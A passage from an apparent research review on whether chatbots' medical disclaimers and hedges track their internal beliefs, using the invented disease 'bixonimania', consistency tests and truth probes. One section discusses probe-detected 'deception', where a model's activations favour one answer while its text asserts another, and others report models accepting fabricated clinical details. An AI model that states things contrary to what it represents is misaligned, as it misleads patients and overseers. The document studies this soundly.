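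GPT-4o also rated the answers, so its ratings could have favoured answers in its own style. Two doctors checked a sample of 240 answers. Their agreement with GPT-4o was moderate to substantial, though generally lower than their agreement with each other.

An answer's score was the highest category it reached. "You should see a doctor today" would score 5 with or without "I am not a doctor" before it. The results therefore show that referrals became more urgent, but not whether statements about the model's limits became more common.

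Grok 3 never stated its limits in Sharma and colleagues' test, but 89% of its answers to Reis and colleagues contained an explicit or urgent referral. A model can write "I am not a doctor" without using any information about the patient. To make "see a doctor" more urgent for the right patients, it has to use some information about their symptoms, if only that the message contains words such as "severe pain".

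Disclaimer rates vary widely between other studies, probably partly because the studies define disclaimers differently. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models in Cerebral Palsy* found disclaimers in 96.9% of GPT-4o's answers about hip X-rays. Its definition covered statements that the model could not give formal medical advice or a diagnosis, and its example also told parents that their child's medical team must review the image. In *Assessing the Quality of AI Responses to Patient Concerns About Axial Spondyloarthritis*, DeepSeek R1 included a health-advice disclaimer in its answers to all 42 questions about an inflammatory disease of the spine. Sharma and colleagues' averages imply a rate of at most about 1% for the same model.

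The wording of a prompt can affect disclaimers as much as the choice of model does. *Assessing large language models as assistive tools in medical consultations* tested three models on questions about Kawasaki disease, a childhood illness that inflames the blood vessels, using different prompts. With one prompt, disclaimers or advice to see a professional appeared in 1.3% of GPT-4o's answers, 6.7% of Claude 3.5's and 20.0% of Gemini 1.5's. With another, the rate was around 70% for all three. The change in prompt probably affected the models' register, since it could not have changed what they had learned about the disease.

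### Hedges as a warning of error

If a model hedged whenever it lacked the relevant information, hedged answers should be wrong more often than others. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Wrong with Confidence* without asking the models how sure they were. They paired each of 142 factual questions with a version that left out what the question was about. For instance, a question asking which tribe Geronimo was chief of became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Five open-weight models from the Gemma, gpt-oss, Qwen and Nemotron families answered both versions.

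Two raters marked the answers right or wrong and sorted them by wording into three levels. "Hedged" answers contained phrases such as "I think" or "might", "qualified" answers contained words such as "likely" or were plain statements, and "assertive" answers contained words such as "definitely".

The models hedged wrong answers more often than right ones (24.7% compared with 11.1%), but they left 75.3% of wrong answers unhedged. This share ranged from 60.8% for Gemma 4 31B to 82.5% for Nemotron 3 Super. A reader who trusted only unhedged answers would still often have been misled, because 40.2% of them were wrong, compared with 64.0% of hedged answers.

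Sadi and colleagues summarise the strength of the signal with a measure called AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Suppose someone picks one wrong answer and one right answer at random. AUROC is the probability that the wrong one is the more hedged of the two, with a tie counting as half. A value of 1 means that hedges separate wrong answers from right ones perfectly, and 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. If the only distinction is between hedged and unhedged, the calculation is:

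- only the wrong answer is hedged: 0.247 × 0.889 ≈ 0.22
- both or neither are hedged: about 0.70, which counts as 0.35
- AUROC ≈ 0.22 + 0.35 = 0.57

Sadi and colleagues obtained 0.56 with all three levels of wording. Most pairs are ties because most answers contain no hedge, so even a real difference in hedging rates helps a reader little in judging a single answer.

*MRI-Eval* (2026) found no usable signal. It tested four models on the physics of magnetic resonance imaging and the operation of General Electric's scanners. Across 5,460 free-text answers, the value was about 0.50 for every model.

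Disclaimers about the speaker may be no better at warning of harmful answers. For each of ten fictional cases, *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* compared how often the answers were potentially harmful with how often they contained a disclaimer such as "I am not a physician". For DeepSeek R1, the two rates were almost uncorrelated.

Hedges may reflect a model's internal state even if they are only weakly linked to errors. If a model represents a false answer as certain, a hedge that reflects its internal state should be absent. To find out whether hedges follow internal uncertainty, researchers would have to measure that uncertainty separately. Sadi and colleagues explicitly limit their claims to behaviour.

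The incomplete questions come closer to a test, because naming a chief's tribe requires a guess when the question doesn't identify the chief. In 33.7% of these cases, the response was a request for clarification or a refusal to answer. Of the answers given, 52.0% were wrong, compared with 39.1% for the complete questions. Yet hedges appeared in 27.3% of the wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22.3% of those to complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 27 of 471 answers mentioned the missing information or identified the chief, place or event assumed.

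The models seem to have often guessed without saying so, though the set-up may have encouraged this. The instructions asked for accurate and concise answers, and a model can shorten an answer by dropping "I think". Some incomplete questions also contained enough detail to point strongly to the answer.

### Surer models or a new house style

The two main possible explanations for the fall in medical disclaimers are that newer models are more confident in their answers and that developers trained them to write less cautiously. Sharma and colleagues could not attribute the fall to any particular change, because the companies do not publish how their models' safety features work.

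Models that diagnosed the images more accurately added fewer disclaimers, which is the best evidence that models leave disclaimers out because they are more certain. The correlation was −0.64 across all images and −0.70 for mammograms. It was also negative for X-rays and skin images, but not statistically significant. But these correlations compare whole models, so anything else that changed as models improved, including training in style, could have produced them.

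Greater certainty is also an odd reason for a model to stop saying that it is not a doctor. A model that reads X-rays better has less need to write "this might be pneumonia", but it is still not a doctor. But people mention their lack of qualifications more readily when they feel unsure, and a model could have learned that habit from their writing, so certainty might reduce this kind of disclaimer too.

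The differences between developers are easier to explain by style than by certainty. Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.5 had almost the same disclaimer rate on text questions, but on chest X-rays Gemini's rate was 68.8% and GPT-4.5's was zero. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, a study of questions about low back pain, found that ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet included a disclaimer in all their answers to 25 text questions and in none of their answers to five questions with images. If certainty explained this difference, both models would have to be much surer about the images than about the text.

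OpenAI described one such change of style when it introduced GPT‑5.3 Instant, promising "fewer disclaimers" after feedback that the previous version could sound overly cautious or preachy. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant System Card* (3 March 2026) describes the safety measures as largely the same as before. The release came about a year after Sharma and colleagues collected their answers, so it cannot explain their results, but it does show that a developer will cut disclaimers because users dislike them.

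Companies can also put the warning outside the chatbot's answers. *Response Quality of AI-Generated Answers to Orthodontic Patient Concerns* notes that services for patients usually show disclaimers in the interface, not in each answer, so it prompted the models to leave them out. OpenAI's terms of use, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*, bar tailored medical advice "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". A warning in the terms protects the company whether or not the model writes one. Morton's *AI chatbots aren't giving patients safety warnings for imaging exams* reports Sharma and colleagues' point that no consistent, enforceable rule requires disclaimers in the answers.

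A change in style probably explains most of the fall, although a developer could have chosen to remove warnings because its models had become more accurate.

An experiment could separate them by comparing two versions of a model on the same questions. Researchers would first estimate how sure each version is of each answer, for example by asking the question 20 times and recording how often the diagnosis stays the same. The overall disclaimer rate for a version is then:

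rate = Σ P(confidence level) × P(disclaimer | confidence level)

The sum runs over all confidence levels. If the newer version is more confident but otherwise unchanged, more of its answers will fall into the high-confidence groups, but an answer at any given level will be as likely to carry a disclaimer as before. If the developer changed the style, disclaimers will become rarer even among answers at the same confidence level. Sharma and colleagues recommend a similar comparison for future work. Agreement among repeated answers is an imperfect measure of confidence, though, since a model can make the same wrong guess 20 times.

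Even a clear result would not show what the model represents when it writes a disclaimer. A model that had learned only to add warnings after alarming words could produce disclaimers at the same rates as one that represented the limits of its medical competence. Similarly, a stock denial of bixonimania can match an informed one.

A missing disclaimer is just as hard to interpret. The November version of GPT-4o never wrote that it was an AI when shown a mammogram, but it may well have done so if asked.

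## Tests of whether a model's other answers fit its disclaimer

A chatbot can deny that bixonimania is real in one answer and advise a patient to have it treated in another. Researchers can look for such mismatches by asking several questions whose answers should depend on the same information. If a model represents bixonimania as invented, it should say the disease is not real, decline to recommend treatment, bet against finding it in a medical textbook and leave it out of a differential diagnosis (a list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms).

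Some of these questions are more informative than others. A model that had never seen the name would also leave bixonimania out of a differential diagnosis, so the omission is weak evidence that the model represents the disease as invented. Treatment advice is ambiguous because rest and eye drops may relieve sore eyes whatever the cause, so a model could sensibly recommend them while denying that the disease exists. A better test is to ask about something that makes sense only if the disease exists, such as whether a clinic should buy the detection program from the first preprint.

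### Sixteen answers and one hidden number

Smolin and Wilder turned this idea into a measurement. In keeping with interpretationism, which ties belief to predictable behaviour, they tested whether one hidden number per case could predict a model's answers to 16 differently worded questions. They used 500 cases in each of three domains:

- patients from a United States health survey, some of whom had chronic kidney disease
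- games of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who among them secretly has the role of werewolf
- social-science experiments, for which the model had to predict which of two conditions gave the higher average result

The model received 16 prompts about each kidney patient. Three were questions about the probability of disease, to be answered with a number, on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", or as one of five ranges. A fourth was simply whether to screen the patient. The other 12 each contained a decision rule. Four set a probability above which the model should recommend screening, four offered a bet on the disease, and four specified how much worse it was to miss a sick patient than to screen a healthy one.

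These rules came in sets of three that shared the same break-even probability. Suppose a bet gains r points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point if not. If the probability of disease is p, the bet breaks even when r × p = 1 − p, which gives p = 1/(r + 1). For r = 19, that is 5%. A model that accepts this bet should therefore also recommend screening when the threshold is 5% or when a missed case is 19 times as bad as a needless screening.

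Smolin and Wilder assumed that each case has a hidden value z between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief that, for example, this patient has kidney disease. For every yes-or-no question, they related z to the probability of a yes:

logit Pr(yes | z) = a + b·logit(z)

The logit of a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)). The constant a reflects how readily the model says yes to that question, and b reflects how strongly its answer depends on z. Smolin and Wilder required b to be positive, so that a stronger belief always makes a yes more likely. Each question has its own a and b, which are the same for every case, and each case has its own z, which is the same for every question. These shared values make the test demanding, because a separate hidden number for every answer could fit any behaviour. The numerical probability answers fix the scale of z, since the method assumes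 that they scatter around it.

Smolin and Wilder estimated a and b from most of the cases and set 20% aside for testing. For each test case, they inferred z from the three probability answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. They scored the predictions by concordance, which is the share of pairs of cases put in the right order (0.5 is chance). Concordance was about 0.8 to 0.95 for the most capable models and much lower for weaker ones. For the most capable models, predictions also remained accurate for a type of rule or a domain that they had left out of the fitting.

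A model's stated probability was a fairly good measure of z. For the best models, that answer alone achieved over 90% of the predictive performance that Smolin and Wilder got from using all the other answers. If the same holds for disclaimers, a capable model's statement that a disorder is very unlikely to be real should predict well how it will answer related questions.

But the experiment did not include invented diseases. The medical cases asked whether a particular patient had a well-established disease, and a model could answer those questions coherently without being coherent about whether a disease exists. A single hidden number, z, might also be too coarse to represent "not a real disorder". Adding a second hidden number did not improve Smolin and Wilder's predictions, but each of their cases had only one unknown. For a disorder, a low z could mean that someone invented it, that the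 manuals do not list it, or that the model does not recognise the name. Researchers would need questions that separate these possibilities, such as whether anyone has ever had the condition.

### What a 60% treatment rate would mean

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a model writes that bixonimania is almost certainly not a real disorder, and a researcher takes this to imply a 5% degree of belief that it is real (z = 0.05). The odds are 1 to 19, so logit(z) is −2.94. The researcher then asks the model many times, in separate conversations, whether to start a treatment that makes sense only if bixonimania exists.

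With a = 0 and b = 1, the probability of a yes equals z, so the model should recommend the treatment in 5% of runs. With b = 0.5, the answer depends less on the belief, so the logit halves to −1.47 and the rate moves towards 50%, reaching about 19%.

Suppose the model recommends the treatment in 60% of runs. The logit of 0.6 is about 0.41, which is positive, so with a = 0 no positive b could produce this rate from z = 0.05. The model may be basing its recommendation on a much higher probability of disease than its disclaimer implies. Or it may recommend this treatment even when the disease is very unlikely, perhaps because the treatment is harmless. It may instead recommend the treatment by default, whatever it represents about the disease.

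Bixonimania alone cannot separate these explanations. But a and b belong to the question, not the disease, so the researcher can ask about another condition that the model considers equally likely to be real or not:

| Explanation | z for bixonimania | a | b | Expected rate when z = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger belief than stated | 0.60 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| Low bar for treatment | 0.05 | 3.35 | 1 | 97% |
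| Habit | any value | 0.41 | 0 | 60% |

A rate near 97% would fit a sincere disclaimer, because the model would be recommending treatment on very weak suspicion. A rate near 50% would suggest that the disclaimer and the treatment advice do not come from the same belief. If the rate stayed at 60% for every disease, the advice would not be evidence about the disclaimer.

### Confidence in words and in action

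In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's decisions use information that its stated probability leaves out. This would be the case if, for example, a model stated a 30% risk of heart disease for each of two patients but diagnosed it more often in the one who really had it.

Yamin and colleagues found such extra information in all 16 combinations of four diagnostic tasks and four models or reasoning settings. Using the model's decision along with its stated probability reduced the error in predicting the true diagnosis by about 15% on average for Llama 4 Scout. The average reduction was about 5% to 6% for DeepSeek R1 and two settings of GPT-5, with wide margins of error. Decisions still generally moved in the same direction as the stated probabilities, and only one combination clearly broke this pattern. A hedge such as "I am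 not certain" may therefore reflect only part of what guides a model's decisions.

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) found larger gaps in three experiments in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*. They tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and five other models, and measured confidence by asking the models how confident they were, by reading the probabilities the models gave to possible answers and, in some tests, by asking the same question repeatedly.

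In the first experiment, the models estimated the chances of future events and then bet on them at the odds of a prediction market, with instructions to bet in line with their beliefs. No model chose the side favoured by its own estimate more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models chose the opposite side most of the time. The bets were not random, however, since a model's choices of side correlated at about 0.9 between two versions of the task that valued money differently.

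Nearly all the models had passed a warm-up in which they bet on a fair coin at unfair odds, so they could apparently do the task. But the warm-up could not detect whether a model was simply backing the likelier outcome, because neither side of a fair coin is likelier. Suppose a model thinks an event is 70% likely and the market price implies 80%. The model should bet against the event, because the market overprices it. If it simply backed the likelier outcome, it would bet on the event and appear to contradict itself.

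The other two experiments avoid this problem. In one, the models could use a search tool to look up the answer to a trivia question if they were unsure. In the other, a user told them their answer was wrong. The models generally searched more when they were less confident and defended confident answers more often, but both relationships were only moderate. For the Mistral model, stated confidence had almost no relationship with searching. Models whose confidence better matched how often they were right were barely more consistent in their actions.

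Pal and colleagues find it plausible that their measures of confidence miss the state that guides action, or that a model has no fixed confidence that it uses in every situation. Smolin and Wilder's results suggest a third explanation for bets. Their weaker models often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision in another form. Such a model could hold one belief about an event but translate it badly into a bet. The strongest models showed little of this difference between bets and other decisions.

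Other recent experiments still find gaps between the confidence models state and how they act. Models in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) often stated their uncertainty accurately but acted as if mistakes hardly mattered, even when the penalties were severe. In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026), researchers added fabricated evidence to unanswerable questions. Models then committed to an answer 48 percentage points more often, but their stated probabilities moved only about 3 points further from 50%. The bixonimania preprints could similarly have made a chatbot more likely to advise patients without much changing its stated probability that the disease was real.

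A model's choices can reasonably differ from its stated beliefs. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) compared the beliefs that models stated with beliefs inferred from the experiments they chose. The two correlated at 0.76, yet in 35% of batches the models never picked an option they had rated highest. A scientist might do the same, because a less promising option can teach her more.

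Consistency also doesn't guarantee truth. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) points out that a model can act in line with a stated probability that is badly wrong.

### Biases that a model disavows

Models' words and behaviour also differ on social stereotypes. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) first gave GPT-4 standard tests of bias, and it did well. When a question didn't give enough information to choose between two people, GPT-4 correctly said so 98% of the time.

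They then gave eight models, including GPT-4, lists of words to pair with one of two groups. To score an answer, they added the share of positive words paired with the favoured group to the share of negative words paired with the other group, and subtracted 1. A score of 0 means no bias and 1 means a perfect match with the stereotype. In one example, GPT-4 paired all eight positive words with "white" and all eight negative words with "black", for a score of 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Across the models, the pairings followed 19 of the 21 stereotypes tested.

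However, a pairing is weak evidence against a disavowal. The task forces the model to choose, and it can choose the words that people most often write together, even if it doesn't represent the stereotype as true. Similarly, a model that represented bixonimania as a hoax would probably still pair the name with "blue light", because reports of the hoax mention blue light.

Bai and colleagues therefore also tested decisions. GPT-4 overwhelmingly disagreed with statements such as "women are bad at managing people". But when it had to divide a wedding workshop and a management workshop between a couple called Julia and Ben, it tended to give management to Ben. The biases in decisions were weaker than those in the word pairings, but the conflict between GPT-4's stated views and its decisions resembles that between denying a disease and recommending treatment for it.

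The disavowals may depend on how a question is asked. *What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?* (2024), a comment on an earlier version of the study, argues that further training changes a model's responses only to certain kinds of input. Many other prompts can fall outside that range, so the size of the measured bias depends on which prompts researchers choose. *Could you be wrong* (2025) followed up one of ChatGPT's word pairings with the question "could you be wrong?", and ChatGPT immediately pointed out the bias. The model could evidently produce the criticism, but the pairing task had not prompted it to. A chatbot might likewise say that an invented disease isn't real when asked directly, but accept it without comment in a patient's notes.

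### Invented terms in clinical notes

*Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) tested how six models respond to invented medical details that a prompt presents as fact. Each of the 300 short clinical cases written for the test contained one such detail. The details included a blood test called "serum neurostatin" and a "cardiac spiral sign", according to HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled By Fake Medical Info*. Depending on the model, 50% to 82% of the answers repeated or elaborated on the invented detail.

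These rates alone do not show that the models contradicted what they represented, because a model that represented serum neurostatin as a real test would naturally discuss it. To find a contradiction, researchers would also have to ask the same model, in a new conversation, whether the test exists. If the model answered no but still interpreted the result in a patient's notes, it would not be applying that answer when it responded to clinical questions.

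In a second round of the experiment, Omar and colleagues added a warning that some of the information might be inaccurate, and the average rate fell from 66% to 44%, according to EMARKETER's *Most GenAI chatbots are vulnerable to hallucinations*. The warning did not identify the false detail, so in some cases the models may already have had information that the term was suspect but not used it until they were warned. But the warning could also have simply made the models more cautious. Researchers could check by adding it to cases that contain only real terms, because a model that had merely become more cautious would also start to question real blood tests.

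HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation* describes a later study in which the same group tested 20 models with more than 3.4 million prompts containing medical misinformation. Some of the false claims came from social media, and others were recommendations the researchers had inserted into real hospital discharge notes. Eyal Klang, one of the senior researchers, concludes in Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* that a claim's wording affects these models' answers more than whether the claim is correct. Confident medical language can lead them to treat a false claim as true. If so, a model might deny that bixonimania exists when answering a casual question but accept it in a discharge note, because the two texts call for different styles of answer.

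### People are inconsistent too

One reply to these findings is that people contradict themselves in the same ways, and nobody concludes that they have no beliefs. Smolin and Wilder note that people find it hard to turn vague beliefs into exact numbers, and that their answers depend on how a question is asked. Bai and colleagues similarly note that Americans strongly support equal opportunities at work, but many behave differently when they decide whom to help, date or hire.

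The reply is right that a single contradiction should not disqualify a belief. But it does not show that a model's disclaimer expresses a belief, because unrelated habits would also produce contradictions. The relevant test is whether the contradictions follow a pattern that a shared belief could explain.

Suppose a model gives an event a 60% chance but declines a bet that gains 2 points if the event happens and loses 1 point if it does not. By the model's own estimate, the bet has an expected gain of 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 points, so declining looks irrational. If the model accepts the same bet whenever it gives an event at least an 80% chance, it is too cautious about betting, but its bets still depend on its belief. If it accepts bets on unlikely events as often as on likely ones, the belief behind its estimates does not explain its bets. The fitted values distinguish the two cases, since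 a is low for bets in the first and b is near zero in the second.

### When the disclaimer is already in the conversation

A model's answers can also agree for a reason unrelated to belief. Suppose a user asks whether bixonimania is real, the model says it isn't, and the user then asks whether to see an ophthalmologist about it. Because the denial is now part of the text the model is continuing, the next answer can agree with it even if the denial was a stock phrase.

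Pal and colleagues' results suggest that words already in a conversation can have this effect. In one variation of the experiment with user challenges, they told the models to state their confidence at the end of their answers. The models' later decisions to defend or change an answer became more consistent with their separately measured confidence. On a scale from −1 to 1, consistency rose by 0.19 when Pal and colleagues measured confidence by repeated sampling, but by only 0.01 when they read it from answer probabilities. Asking only for shorter answers also raised consistency by 0.10 when confidence was measured by repeated sampling, so the stated confidence may account for only part of the change.

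To keep one question from affecting the answer to another, researchers can ask each in a fresh conversation, as Yamin and colleagues did for probabilities and decisions. They point out that in studies of people, asking about a belief can influence what the person does next. Starting a new conversation with web search switched off avoids this problem in a model, but there is no equivalent for people because a researcher cannot erase a participant's memory of the first question.

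Smolin and Wilder measured how much a model's probabilities depend on the reasoning it has just written. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five separate pieces of reasoning about each case, and asked for a probability five times after each piece. About half of the variation in a model's probabilities for the same case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. In a related test, answers given after one piece of reasoning helped predict answers given after another, but usually less well than answers given after the same piece did. A model's inferred belief therefore seems to depend on what it has just written as well as on its weights and the facts of the case.

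Starting a new conversation does not stop a written disclaimer from influencing the model's answer, because the model can write the disclaimer again before answering. All 16 of Smolin and Wilder's prompts told the model to give its reasoning first. A model asked whether a clinic should buy the bixonimania detector might begin with "bixonimania is not a recognised condition" and then advise against buying it. That advice would fit the disclaimer even if the name had only triggered a familiar phrase. Researchers could ask for an immediate one-word answer, or delete the disclaimer from the reasoning and let the model continue. If the model still advised against the purchase, the written disclaimer could not be the only reason its answers were consistent.

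## Reading internal states and comparing them with what the model writes

A model may contain information about bixonimania that never appears in its answers, or it may write a denial without containing any such information. Researchers can look for both mismatches by training a probe on the model's activations and comparing the probe's readings with the model's text. This requires the model's weights, so most of the evidence comes from small open-weight models, and the rest from Anthropic's work on its own Claude models.

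### Training and testing a truth probe

Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, compared probe readings with the answers of two early language models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. They joined questions to right and wrong answers, trained a linear probe on the activations at the last token and converted its score, w·h + b, into a probability that the answer is correct:

p(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

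They tested the probe on other questions. To measure what the model would write, they compared the probabilities it gave to the possible answers. The probe and the text disagree when the probe favours one answer and the model's probabilities favour the other.

Their use of probabilities instead of a single printed answer matters because a random draw can produce a word the model gave a low probability. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, calls treating such a draw as the model's preference "selection misattribution".

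The probes were more accurate than the models' answers on all three question sets. For GPT-J, the gap was under one percentage point on general yes-or-no questions (62.5% for the probe, 61.8% for the model's answers) but over 20 points on short factual claims (71.0% and 50.4%). Some researchers had taken such gaps as signs that models "lie", because the model seemed to represent the right answer internally while giving the wrong one.

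Liu and colleagues sorted the disagreements between the probe and the text into confabulation, "deception" and heterogeneity. Suppose a model gives 95% probability to the answer that bixonimania is real. If the probe gives that answer only 45%, it has found no firm answer in the activations and the text is overconfident, which is confabulation. If the probe gives it 5%, the probe and the text support opposite answers, both with high confidence, which is "deception". Heterogeneity shows up only across many questions, when the probe does better on some and the text on others. For example, the probe might do better on childhood diseases and the text on tropical ones.

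The paper itself puts "deception" in quotation marks. A model that believed one thing and chose to say another would produce a confident contradiction, but other causes could produce one too. Such contradictions were rare on two of the three question sets and common only on the factual claims, where the probe also made many mistakes.

A weighted average of the two sets of probabilities, with the weight chosen on separate questions, beat the probe alone in four of six cases. For GPT-J on science questions, accuracy rose from 88.6% to 90.5%. The text therefore contained some information that the probe had missed. This is hard to explain if the model had a complete internal answer and merely misreported it.

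The comparison also favoured the probe, because it had learned from many labelled examples while the model answered without any. When Liu and colleagues trained GPT2-XL on correct answers, its accuracy exceeded the probe's by 6.9 points on science questions and 4.0 points on factual claims. Both models are very old, and neither had the post-training that gives chatbots their disclaimers. The classification is still useful, because a chatbot's false claim that "bixonimania is a rare condition" could belong to any of the three kinds.

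### When a false answer looks like a remembered fact

A probe learns whatever feature separates right from wrong answers in its training examples, and that feature is not necessarily truth. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that the feature is mostly whether the model is recalling something it has learned about the subject.

The researchers gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B 12,293 unfinished factual sentences, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". A model might complete this one with "Chicago", which is wrong but strongly linked to Obama in the training text. For an obscure person, it might name a plausible city that has no such link to that person.

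Cheang and colleagues told these errors apart by blocking the model's attention to the subject's name. Attention is the mechanism by which a layer uses information from earlier tokens. They counted an error as associated with the subject if blocking attention to the name changed the probabilities for the next word more than it did on average for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise. Llama made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

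They then tested how well different signals separated each type of error from correct answers. The scores are AUROC values, for which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

| Signal | Llama, unassociated | Llama, associated | Mistral, unassociated | Mistral, associated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the subject's activations | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
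| Probe on the last token's activations | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.52 |

The probes detected unassociated errors well but associated ones poorly. Wikipedia page views, which are measured without using the model's activations, predicted the unassociated errors nearly as well. A probe that seems to detect falsehood may therefore be detecting that the subject is unfamiliar.

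This makes probe results for bixonimania hard to interpret. A model that had learned the preprints thoroughly would complete "bixonimania is caused by" with "blue light" because it strongly associates the two, and its activations might closely resemble those for a true statement about rubella. A model that had never encountered the name in training would look uncertain. A probe of this kind could classify the disease as real in the first model and doubtful in the second, although neither model represents it as a hoax.

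Cheang and colleagues also trained Llama to refuse questions that had led to unassociated errors and to keep its correct answers. It then refused 82% of new questions of that type, but only 28% of those that produced associated errors and 29.5% of those it had previously answered correctly. So a model's "I don't know" could follow an internal state fairly closely and still be missing when a familiar name leads to a wrong answer. The experiment covers only short factual completions by two models, so the results may differ for longer answers.

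### Statements about things that do not exist

A probe that can only label statements true or false has no obvious label for "bixonimania causes pink eyelids". One could call the statement false because nobody has the disease, or neither true nor false because it describes nothing.

In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) used a probe with separate directions for true, false and neither. They tested 21 open models on affirmative and negated statements about cities, medical treatments and word meanings. Some of the "neither" statements came from well-known fiction, and others used newly generated names, as in "Alumil is indicated for the treatment of reticers".

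They first counted the true statements that the probe accepted. Then they relabelled a group of "neither" statements as true, retrained the probe and counted again:

retraction rate = accepted true statements that the new probe rejects / true statements accepted at first

If the original probe accepted 300 true statements and the retrained probe rejected 30 of them, the retraction rate would be 10%. In a parallel test without a probe, Dies and colleagues put 100 of the fictional or synthetic statements into the prompt and asked the model whether a true statement was true, false or neither. Unfamiliar synthetic statements generally caused more retractions than familiar fictional ones, and the rate in the prompting test often exceeded 50%.

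Only the prompting test could show a model changing its judgement. Retraining a probe moves the researchers' dividing line without changing the model or its activations, so a retraction there shows how the groups of statements lie relative to each other. In the prompting test, the model processed 100 strange claims, but it may have taken them as a sign that the whole exercise was about an imaginary world.

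In early 2024, bixonimania resembled the synthetic diseases because almost no text mentioned it. After the press coverage, it became more like a disease from fiction, familiar and known to be invented. A change in a probe's reading between an older and a newer model could reflect that familiarity, even if neither model represented the disease as real.

Sentences about the same invented disease can also need different labels. "Neither" may fit "bixonimania causes pink eyelids", but "bixonimania is not a real disorder" is true. Researchers therefore have to decide whether they are classifying the disease or a sentence about it.

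### Whether a reading survives "not"

The probes that Herrmann and Levinstein examined failed when "not" was added to some test sentences. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2026) introduces a way to measure this weakness. It builds on Contrast-Consistent Search, which Collin Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022 to find a truth direction without labelled examples.

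The method adds "Yes" and "No" to each statement and gives the two versions scores p₊ and p₋ between 0 and 1. Training minimises:

(p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term is zero when the scores add up to 1, as they should if exactly one version is right. A probe could achieve that by always giving both versions a score of 0.5, so the second term pushes one of the scores to be small. Because the training data doesn't label which statements are true, the probe may learn any property that flips between the two versions, such as whether most people would agree with the statement.

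Sadiekh and colleagues applied this to pairs of harmful and harmless claims about social groups. In many pairs the only difference was the word "not". Their Contradiction Index measures how far the probe agrees with both members of a pair or rejects both:

CI = p(A, yes) × p(B, yes) + p(A, no) × p(B, no)

For example, let A be "bixonimania is a real disorder" and B be "bixonimania is not a real disorder". Suppose a probe scores A at 0.10 with "yes" and 0.90 with "no". If the probe scores B at 0.92 and 0.08, the index is (0.10 × 0.92) + (0.90 × 0.08), or about 0.16. If "not" has no effect on the probe's scores, B gets the same scores as A and the index rises to 0.82. If all four scores are 0.5, the index is 0.5.

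A control replaced "not" with a meaningless marker, "ttt". Of the 16 models, those that had consistently separated harmful from harmless claims scored worse after the substitution, while the others did not. In the first group, the readings therefore depended on the negation itself and not just on the presence of an extra token.

The same control would suit a probe for disclaimers, though the published test was about harmful claims rather than diseases. Even a probe that handled "not" perfectly would not resolve the ambiguity of "real", because it should rate the denials about bixonimania and homosexuality as equally true.

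### Comparing a hedge with internal confidence

A hedge such as "I am not certain" should be compared with a reading of the model's internal confidence. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, compared three measures of confidence in five small Qwen2.5 models. They asked the models how confident they were, sampled ten answers to each question to measure how much the answers agreed, and trained probes to predict that agreement from the model's activations before it began to answer. They fixed their main hypotheses and tests in advance.

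Of 831 questions, 90 had low stated confidence but high agreement between answers, while 9 had high stated confidence but low agreement. This initially suggested that the models hedged far too much, and it could be read as evidence that cautious language hides a confident internal state.

The ratio came largely from the cut-off of 0.5 between "low" and "high". Ghosh and colleagues first rescaled stated confidence to match how often the models were right. After rescaling, stated confidence never passed 0.5 in eight of the nine combinations of model and question set, so it could almost never count as high. A question with stated confidence of 0.45 and agreement of 0.55 would count as excessive hedging, although the two differ by only 0.10. Without the cut-off, the average difference between the two measures was −0.006. The 90 cases also came from only two of the combinations.

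The models' stated confidence was inconsistent. Their ratings on a scale from 0 to 100 correlated at only 0.13 with their ratings on a scale of five verbal labels. In 13,121 of 15,000 answers, the models gave a number of 90 or more. Yet in 26.8% of those cases they passed when a right answer would earn 1 point and a wrong one would lose 2, even though answering has a positive expected score at any confidence above two thirds. A mismatch between a probe and a hedge could therefore easily come from the way the researchers asked for the hedge.

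On factual questions, the probes became informative in very early layers, but at that depth a classifier that used only the words in the question did at least as well in 9 of 11 cases. Probes on deeper layers beat the word classifier in all 11, which suggests that the activations hold information beyond the question's wording. However, the researchers had kept only cases in which a probe on at least one layer beat that classifier.

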